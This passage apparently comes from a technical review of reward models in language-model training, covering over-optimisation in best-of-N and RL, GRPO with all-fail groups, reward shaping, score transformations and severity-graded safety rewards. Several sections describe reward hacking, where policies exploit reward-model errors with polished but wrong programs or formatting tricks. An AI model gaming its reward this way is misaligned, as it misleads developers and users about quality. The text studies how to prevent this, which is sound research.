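μ_c + σ_c × √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w × √(2 log n),

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Solving for n gives

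n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 1 point larger for wrong answers, n* is exp(2), or about 7 samples. If the standard deviation is only half a point larger, n* is exp(8), or about 3,000, so halving the difference in spread raises the safe number of samples more than 400-fold. The formula is approximate, especially for small n, and it leaves out how common correct answers are.

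### Measurements on real reward models

To see which pattern real reward models follow, Yano and colleagues used six of them to score 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model in mathematics and programming. They reported each reward model's average scores and variances on three of the data sets. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems, 71% of cases met both conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall.

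That figure overstates the danger, because a larger variance does harm only if it comes from high scores. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. A wrong answer with an unusually low score adds to the variance but can never get the top score. The catch-up point can also be far beyond any practical number of samples. With average figures for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the formula gives a little over 100 samples for Llama 3 8B's answers on GSM8K, but tens of thousands for its answers on the harder MATH problems.

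Overall accuracy kept rising in most of these experiments. For the four reward models in the table below, it was higher with 8,192 samples than with 32. The right-hand columns cover only the problems with reward hacking, meaning those where more sampling eventually lowered accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Reward hacking, n = 32 | Reward hacking, n = 8,192 |
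|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

An average over many problems can therefore hide serious failures on some of them. Yano and colleagues reduced the damage with a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling there. For the last reward model in the table, the rule raised accuracy on the affected problems from 5.7% to 11.6% at the largest budget.

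*Whether or Where?* looked for failures at budgets that developers are more likely to use. It tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. With Starling-7B, for example, the highest-scoring program of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one.

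The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more often described what the function does, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python. The same reward model could also overrate one policy's programs and not another's. The programs Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

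These six reward models were bad at ranking programs in general, with accuracies between 39% and 54%. The simulated reward model that fails at the top despite 83% accuracy therefore shows what is possible, but the researchers did not find a real example. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically reliable decline when it saw both question and answer. Overrating seems uncommon at ordinary budgets, at least where one can check the answers. Neither study covers essays or advice, which no program can check.

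### From selection to training

Training, unlike best-of-N, can make a rare output common. Suppose one output in 1,000 is poor but scores one point higher than all the others, which score the same. Best-of-16 returns the poor output 1.6% of the time. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the poor output's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and produces it 96% of the time.

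The size of an error also matters here, unlike in best-of-N. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors that can be arbitrarily large. They proved that if the scores of the starting policy's outputs have a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting policy.

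A policy can sometimes raise its average score with little KL divergence by writing extremely high-scoring outputs very rarely. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. The policy can raise its average by at least 1 point by scoring above 100 in 1% of its outputs, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. It can do the same by scoring above 10,000 in 0.01% of its outputs, at a divergence of only about 0.002. The same gain takes less divergence when the outputs are more extreme, so a KL penalty does not discourage them. If scores are normally distributed, more extreme outputs require more divergence. Raising the average by a point then takes a divergence of about 5 with outputs that score above 10, and about 10 with outputs that score above 20.

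The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit rules them out, but it does not stop ordinary overrating, as in the earlier example, where the poor output needed a lead of only one point.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality keeps increasing as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues had instead observed a decline, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in real reward models depend on quality. They give an example in which errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only in outputs of middling quality. Extreme selection then yields outputs of only average quality. One of the models they tested, Starling-7B, later failed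 on Python problems in *Whether or Where?*, so light-tailed scores overall were evidently not enough to keep wrong programs from the top.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given divergence from the starting policy, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward score. At equal reward scores, the two methods' gold scores were more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

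Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the win rates of policies trained this way. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

More preference data allows stronger optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

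√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and in their model the data contain no information about the quality of any other output. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify an increase in K of only about 2.3. On this formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the role of the human labellers, both for best-of-N and for a policy that shifts probability towards high scores.

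How much the order of low scores matters in training depends on what the training is for. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive an update for policies whose users will apply best-of-N afterwards. It multiplies each output's usual update by

N × (share of outputs that score lower)^(N−1),

which is the density from the start of this section. At N = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for an output at the 99th percentile, 3.3 at the 90th and 0.0005 at the median. Misordering in the lower half then has as little effect on training as it has on selection. Ordinary policy gradient methods have no such multiplier, so they require more of a reward model than best-of-N does: it must also keep common poor outputs from scoring above the policy's average.

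## What reward-shaping experiments show when most outputs are poor

When a weak policy produces only failures on a hard prompt, as it may, a binary reward gives it nothing to learn from. Some researchers have addressed this by scoring some failures higher than others. Others have kept the binary reward and changed the prompts or the training algorithm, and this has worked well enough to show that ranking failures is not the only solution.

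### When all eight outputs fail

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs, often eight, and uses their average score to estimate the policy's current average. If all eight fail under a binary reward, every score and the average are 0, so every advantage is 0 too. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all G outputs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

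| Success rate | 8 outputs | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | almost never |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when k of G outputs pass, the strength of GRPO's update is √(k(G − k))/G. With eight outputs, a single pass raises the strength from 0 to 0.33, and four passes give the maximum of 0.5.

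Groups with identical rewards are more common than a policy's average success rate implies, because some prompts are much harder than others. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K in groups of four. If a model with 25% accuracy found every problem equally hard, all four rewards would be identical in 32% of groups. In the logged run, they were identical in 69% of groups, and in most of those all four answers were wrong.

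Graded scores restore a training signal when every output fails. Suppose eight programs all fail, but pass 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 of ten tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The average and the standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.15. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the best program an advantage of about +2.3 and the two worst −1 each. The policy therefore moves towards the program that passed half the tests.

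GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes accuracy among failures more important. If eight programs sampled for the same problem were equally bad and a reward model's scores differed only by random errors of 0.001, GRPO would scale these errors up into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. These advantages would push the policy in an arbitrary direction, whereas a binary reward would give all eight programs the same score and leave the policy unchanged.

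### Partial credit as a first stage

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward on a model that solves puzzles by generating a video of the solution. A binary reward raised the model's success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots without crossing paths, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

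A graded reward, which gave credit for things like keeping the dots in place and filling the grid, raised the FlowFree rate to 7.9%. On mazes, where the model already succeeded often, the rate with the graded reward was 72.2%, so grading the failures brought no benefit. The researchers used groups of 16, and about a third of the FlowFree groups would have contained a success if all the puzzles had been equally hard. The few successes were therefore probably concentrated on easy puzzles.

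Partial credit can also stop working before the policy succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each problem, and training with a binary reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then the reward levelled off with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

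The researchers then switched the partly trained model to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed. Then the pass rate rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test problems. The model therefore needed a reward that ranked failures in order to learn, but only as a first stage. The tests may have been too crude for partial credit to take the model further, since a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. On a harder family of problems, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test.

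Shang and colleagues' experiment with two instructions also had mixed results, with partial credit sometimes leading the model to follow only the easier one. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that giving rewards more often can lower the success rate in other reinforcement learning tasks.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and it can easily teach the wrong thing. A robot footballer that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of scoring. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

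F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discount). A learner that makes progress and then goes back loses what it gained, so it can't profit from going in circles. Ng and his co-authors proved that these bonuses never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

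When a language model writes an answer, each state is the text so far. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole answer add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). All answers to a prompt have the same start, and the guarantee requires finished answers to have the same potential, normally 0, so every answer to that prompt receives the same total bonus.

For example, two failed proofs might both start from a potential of 0.1. The first rises to 0.3 and then 0.5, drops to 0.05 after a mistake in its third step, and ends at 0, so its bonuses are +0.2, +0.2, −0.45 and −0.05. The second goes wrong immediately, dropping to 0.02 and then 0, so its bonuses are −0.08 and −0.02. Both totals are −0.1. GRPO gives each whole answer one score, so the advantages in a group where every answer fails would still be zero. A method that assesses each step separately could encourage the first proof's two sound steps.

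Partial credit for finished answers distinguishes between failures, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. The best output may well stay the same, since a program that passes every test also earns the most partial credit. But the policy could settle on outputs that earn a good partial score and never find a full solution. Switching to a binary reward after a warm-up, as Sun and colleagues did, removes the incentive to keep producing those outputs.

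Methods that assess each step also have trouble when the policy never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two such methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten arms. One method, VinePPO, generates several completions from the points just before and just after each step, and credits the step with the change in success rate. This has the form of potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential. But the model never succeeded from any point, so the success rate stayed at 0 and no step received credit.

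The other method can use a different model to complete the answers. When that model solved 65% or 85% of the problems, at least half of the steps received some credit, but the policy still solved none of the problems and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that these models were too different from the policy for their credit to be useful.

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) presents a way to learn step-by-step rewards for robots without changing which policy is best. The method trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, then rewards the policy for visiting situations typical of success. Robots learned manipulation tasks much faster this way than with a success-or-failure reward. However, the method needs earlier successes to learn from, so it is better suited to a policy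 that occasionally succeeds than to one that never does.

Even where potential-based shaping applies, it may add little. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that it leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged, so any benefit must come from making advantages easier to estimate. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it hardly sped up learning for a simulated humanoid robot compared with ordinary shaping, although learning was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

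### Finding a first success without grading failures

Prakash and Buvanesh got their model to solve the ten-arm networks with only a binary reward. They mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five arms of five nodes each, which the model could sometimes solve. What it learned from the smaller networks carried over to the larger ones.

Only some kinds of easier problems helped. When the mixture included two-arm networks, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess. When the arms were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither strategy helped on the large networks. But a mixture of all the sizes worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which problems will help.

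Sun and colleagues found something similar with Manufactoria. The model had never solved one family of problems, which involved finding patterns. Practice on recognising repeated colour patterns prepared it for that family, but practice on about equally hard problems that treated colours as binary numbers did not. Partial credit has the practical advantage of not requiring a suitable set of related problems.

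Another approach gives the policy the beginning of a correct solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of one set of hard problems within 16 attempts. Supplying part of a reference solution made many previously unlearnable training problems learnable, because some of the completions then passed. This method requires a reference solution, but it doesn't require ranking the failed attempts.

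Nie and colleagues changed only the advantage, replacing the score minus the group average with +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one. When all four answers in a group are wrong, they all lose probability, which shifts to other answers. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, this raises the chance that at least one answer in the group will be correct, provided that the policy already has some chance of success.

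Over 200 steps in groups of four, GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.5% to 73.8% with the fixed advantages, but only to 28.4% with the group average. A milder version of the fixed advantages, which penalised each answer in an all-fail group a quarter as much, reached 45.9%. In groups of eight, the gap was smaller (85.8% against 81.7%), as expected if all-fail groups were the problem.

These gains are weaker evidence that the model learned new skills. In a separate test with many attempts per problem, the fixed advantages raised the success rate of a single attempt by 11.9 points but the chance of success within 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. The starting accuracy was also surprisingly low, given that the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B solves about three quarters of these problems, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers as the checker expected.

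Other methods discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, or calculate advantages from how uncertain the policy was about each word. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several of them. Using a larger set of prompts sometimes seems to be enough. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000. The researchers suggest that too few of the 30 prompts still produced mixed results, but they did not measure how many did.

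### Why reward variance limits the speed of learning

An all-fail group is the extreme case of low reward variance, which weakens the gradient even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy gradient method needs to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The gradient starts small, and the proof shows that it cannot grow quickly once training begins, since the quantities that control its growth are small too. In geometric terms, the landscape that the policy has to climb is nearly flat.

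A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. The accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than any other. The policy then improves in time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is that output's starting probability.

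For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used a strong reward model's scores as the "true" quality. They built five weaker reward models from different mixtures of preference pairs, some written by the policy and some from the UltraFeedback data set. A sixth kept the order of the true scores but reduced their variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

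| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the less accurate models improved it more than the true scores did, but the lead did not last. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the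 highest, at 0.94.

These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one, which has perfect accuracy but produces slow progress, strongly influences them. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise and fall together, so results from these models cannot separate their effects. The evidence that accuracy alone is not enough comes from the squeezed scores.

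High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested. Policies trained on it gained the most reward, but their true quality did not improve the most, because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies.

### Whether weak policies need the right order or only a spread

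Variance does not depend on order. If four outputs are equally likely, giving the highest score to the worst one and the lowest to the best leaves the variance unchanged and trains the policy in the wrong direction. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, if all outputs are equally likely, true quality initially changes at a rate proportional to

correlation(score, quality) × SD(score) × SD(quality),

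where SD is the standard deviation. A reward model therefore needs both a spread of scores and a positive correlation with quality. The table applies the formula to a weak policy that writes four poor outputs, of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, equally often. Ties count as errors.

| Scores given to the four outputs | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
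| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 6 of 6 | 0.0125 | 10% |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 5 of 6 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 1.38, 1.38, 3.62, 3.62 | 4 of 6 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 of 6 | 1.25 | −100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (binary reward) | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0% |

The reward in the fourth row only separates the two worse failures from the two better ones, yet the policy improves almost as fast as with a perfect ranking. A weak policy needs some correct information about which failures are better, but a coarse division provides most of that information. This agrees with the experiments on pairs of weak outputs, where a large contrast mattered more than an exact order.

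With GRPO, the squeezed scores in the second row would train the model as fast as the accurate ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. The formula also describes only the first steps of training. Rapid early improvement can be followed by a long stall, as Shang and colleagues' example of a common mediocre output showed.

For a stronger policy, a reward that only separates good outputs from bad can vary enough to learn from. The variance of a binary reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is about 0.01 at a success rate of 1% and 0.25 at 50%, the maximum for any reward between 0 and 1. For such a policy, partial credit for failures can slow learning by narrowing the gap between failure and success. How accurately a reward model must rank poor outputs thus depends on how often the policy produces better ones.

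### Flattening the top of the scale

Developers can also change the spread by transforming the scores. If the transformation preserves the order, ranking accuracy stays the same, but errors in one part of the scale come to matter more than errors in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the score r with

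log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They define a good answer as one that a labeller would prefer to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability of that preference, so the policy is rewarded for the logarithm of its chance of being good.

Suppose labellers would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice a difference, but at β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. For two poor answers that would win 0.1% and 1% of the time, the factor is about 10 with either kind of score. The transformation therefore keeps the differences between poor answers and removes most of the differences between excellent ones.

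In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a capped reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the probability σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, with answers from the starting model as references. The table compares how much one extra point of score adds to the reward at different places on the scale.

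| Score relative to the reference | Original score | Log-sigmoid (Wang) | Sigmoid (Fu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| +4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The reward model has to be accurate below the reference with the log-sigmoid, and near the reference with the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, the order among very good answers or among very bad ones matters little. Both methods are motivated by the same concern as Zhang and colleagues' work, that errors among high scores do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues try to make the high scores more accurate, while these methods make the policy less sensitive to them.

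Both transformations also limit the effect when a poor answer is badly overrated. Suppose a good answer scores 2 points above the reference and a poor one, by mistake, scores 10 points above it. At β = 0.2, the original scores multiply the odds of the poor answer relative to the good one by exp(40), while either transformation multiplies them by less than 2. However, the poor answer still scores above the reference, so it still counts as good.

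Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a small PaLM 2 model, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every KL divergence from the starting model, training on the transformed scores gave a higher win rate than training on the original ones. At similar divergences, the policy produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. It also relied less on two tricks that the reward models rewarded, formatting answers as lists and advising the user to consult a professional.

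The choice of reference was essential. For helpfulness, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than using the original scores, because zero has no meaning in a Bradley–Terry model.

The log-sigmoid also changes how several rewards combine. One answer might beat the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their original scores add up to about the same total, but adding the transformed scores favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because a high score on one reward compensates less for a low score on the other.

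Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO. After one epoch, the policy trained on the original scores had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 70.8% with PAR and 47.6% with Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one. Very large rewards of either sign can disrupt PPO's critic, the network that it trains to predict rewards, which may be why the log-sigmoid did poorly here.

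The shape of the curve does not fully explain the results. Rescaling the scores by their lowest and highest values so far, with no flattening at the top, gave a win rate of 67.0%. Smaller rewards also make a fixed KL penalty relatively stronger, and strengthening the penalty raised the win rate too. However, standardising the scores by their mean and standard deviation, which is also linear, failed completely.

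In a more direct test, Fu and colleagues moved the steep part of the curve to higher scores, so that the reward rose slowly at first and then sharply. The policy learned more slowly and later began to exploit the reward model. They conclude that low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. Their method made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, and had a limited effect on the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

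Taking the reference from the starting model also adapts these methods to weak policies. If the starting model writes only failures for a prompt, the reference is also a failure, and the steep part of the curve lies among poor outputs. The policy is then rewarded for writing a better failure than before. If the starting model already writes good answers, the steep part lies among those, and the reward model's accuracy matters there instead.

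## When some bad outputs are much worse than others

Giving all poor answers nearly the same reward is reasonable only if they are about equally bad. Under Fu and colleagues' sigmoid, an answer 4 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.018 and one 10 points below gets almost 0, so training barely favors the first. A binary reward gives both the same score. This matters little if both answers are muddled explanations, but a great deal if the second recommends that a patient take ten times the safe dose.

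### Two policies that fail equally often

Suppose two policies each fail on 2% of prompts. Policy A's failures are all clumsy, such as answers in the wrong format, and each does 1 unit of harm. Policy B's failures are mostly clumsy, but one in every 1,000 answers it gives is dangerous and does 1,000 units of harm.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average binary reward | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average reward with half credit for clumsy failures | 0.9900 | 0.9895 |
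| Average harm per answer | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of answers | 1 | 101 |

Policy B does about 50 times as much harm while earning the same binary reward. Giving clumsy failures half credit ranks the policies correctly, but by a margin of only 0.0005.

How a developer grades the failures also changes what training produces. Suppose a starting model writes 80% good answers, 18% clumsy ones and 2% dangerous ones. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results at β = 0.2:

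| Scores for good, clumsy and dangerous answers | Clumsy answers per million | Dangerous answers per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (binary) | 1,500 | 170 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 18,000 | 165 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1,500 | 1 |

Giving clumsy answers partial credit makes them 12 times as common and barely changes the number of dangerous answers. Scoring dangerous answers below zero almost eliminates them. A severity scale therefore prevents harm mainly by adding scores below zero for the worst answers.

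GRPO can cancel this extra penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If seven answers in a group of eight get the same high score and the eighth is bad, the bad answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether it scored 0 or −1,000. Severity affects the update only when the other answers differ in score.

### Separate models of harm

One way to grade harm is to give it a model of its own. For Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, paid workers labelled each answer safe or harmful, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harm labels and rankings trained a cost model, whose loss for each pair is

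−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂).

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer, C₂ is the cost of the other, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which adds a boundary between harmful and safe that a plain Bradley–Terry model lacks. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit, using a penalty that grows when the average exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't.

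Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When Dai and colleagues instead took the costs from a plain safe-or-harmful classifier, harmlessness improved much less. This is direct evidence for ranking answers by harm, although it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as the judge. The ranking was harder to learn than the boundary between safe and harmful. The first cost model classified 95.6% of answers correctly but ordered only 74.5% of pairs correctly. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later released 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with three explicit levels of severity.

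*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) objects that ranking can damage the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. When two safe answers form a pair, the loss raises the cost of the slightly riskier one, perhaps above zero. Five answers make ten pairs but have only five labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels if each label were used once. But the loss above counts an answer's label again in every pair that contains the answer. Once a safe answer's cost is positive, the label pushes that cost down harder than a comparison with a lower-cost answer can push it up. So if the rankings agree with the labels, the best-fitting costs never put a safe answer above zero.

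Their practical complaint is more convincing. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. A cost model that Pandit and colleagues trained on yes-or-no labels classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous", even in refusals. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the policy trained with the new cost model had a 59.5% win rate on harmlessness. But the researchers had also changed the training data and the form of the penalty, so the result doesn't show that ranking harm was the problem.

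A limit on average cost also lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. If 98% of answers have a cost of −2 and 2% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.96, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) documents this pattern in simulated navigation and movement tasks, where policies that met an average limit far exceeded it in a small share of attempts.

Some methods therefore train on the worst fraction of outputs, using a measure called conditional value at risk. The last row of the first table gives an example. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach avoided harmful outputs better than standard RLHF. But the approach needs severity scores to work as intended. If every failure is scored 1, the worst 1% of answers get the same score under policies A and B.

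*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the policy's whole distribution of costs, from the safest answers to the most harmful, with the starting model's. The paper reports less harmful answers than Safe RLHF produces, with competitive helpfulness. Its constraint adds up the improvements at each point of the distribution but does not subtract any deterioration. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint even if its worst answers became worse, unless the developer gave those answers extra weight, which the method allows.

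### Severity in OpenAI's safety training

At least two of OpenAI's methods have ranked bad outputs by how bad they are. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from written rules about how a model should respond. For a request that the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental or rambling refusal ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last. A language model checks simple statements about each answer, such as whether it apologises, and the method adds a weighted sum of the results to the usual reward. The researchers fit the weights with the aim that each answer outscores any lower-ranked one by at least 1 point, so the minimum gap they aim for between a polite and a judgmental refusal is the same as between a judgmental refusal and disallowed content.

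According to human evaluators, 97.3% of the resulting model's answers were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. Those ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, also placed disallowed content at the bottom, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of grading. When Mu and colleagues measured the reward's errors, they counted only comparisons with an ideal answer and did not check whether the reward ranked the two kinds of failure correctly.

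For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted a method that grades violations more finely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that follows the safety policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and a borderline, low-severity violation falls in between. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative. A fully helpful answer with s = 0.5 therefore earns 0.5, which is less than a safe alternative with h = 0.7 but more than a bare refusal with h = 0.1.

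The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The first learned when to refuse, and the second learned to give the most helpful safe answer. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers compared the two models' answers and rated 33% fewer of the second model's clearly unsafe. They also found the second model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the first model's 30% of the time. On openly malicious requests in this category, an automatic grader found slightly more violations from the second model, so it would score worse on a count of failures even though the researchers think its violations were probably milder.

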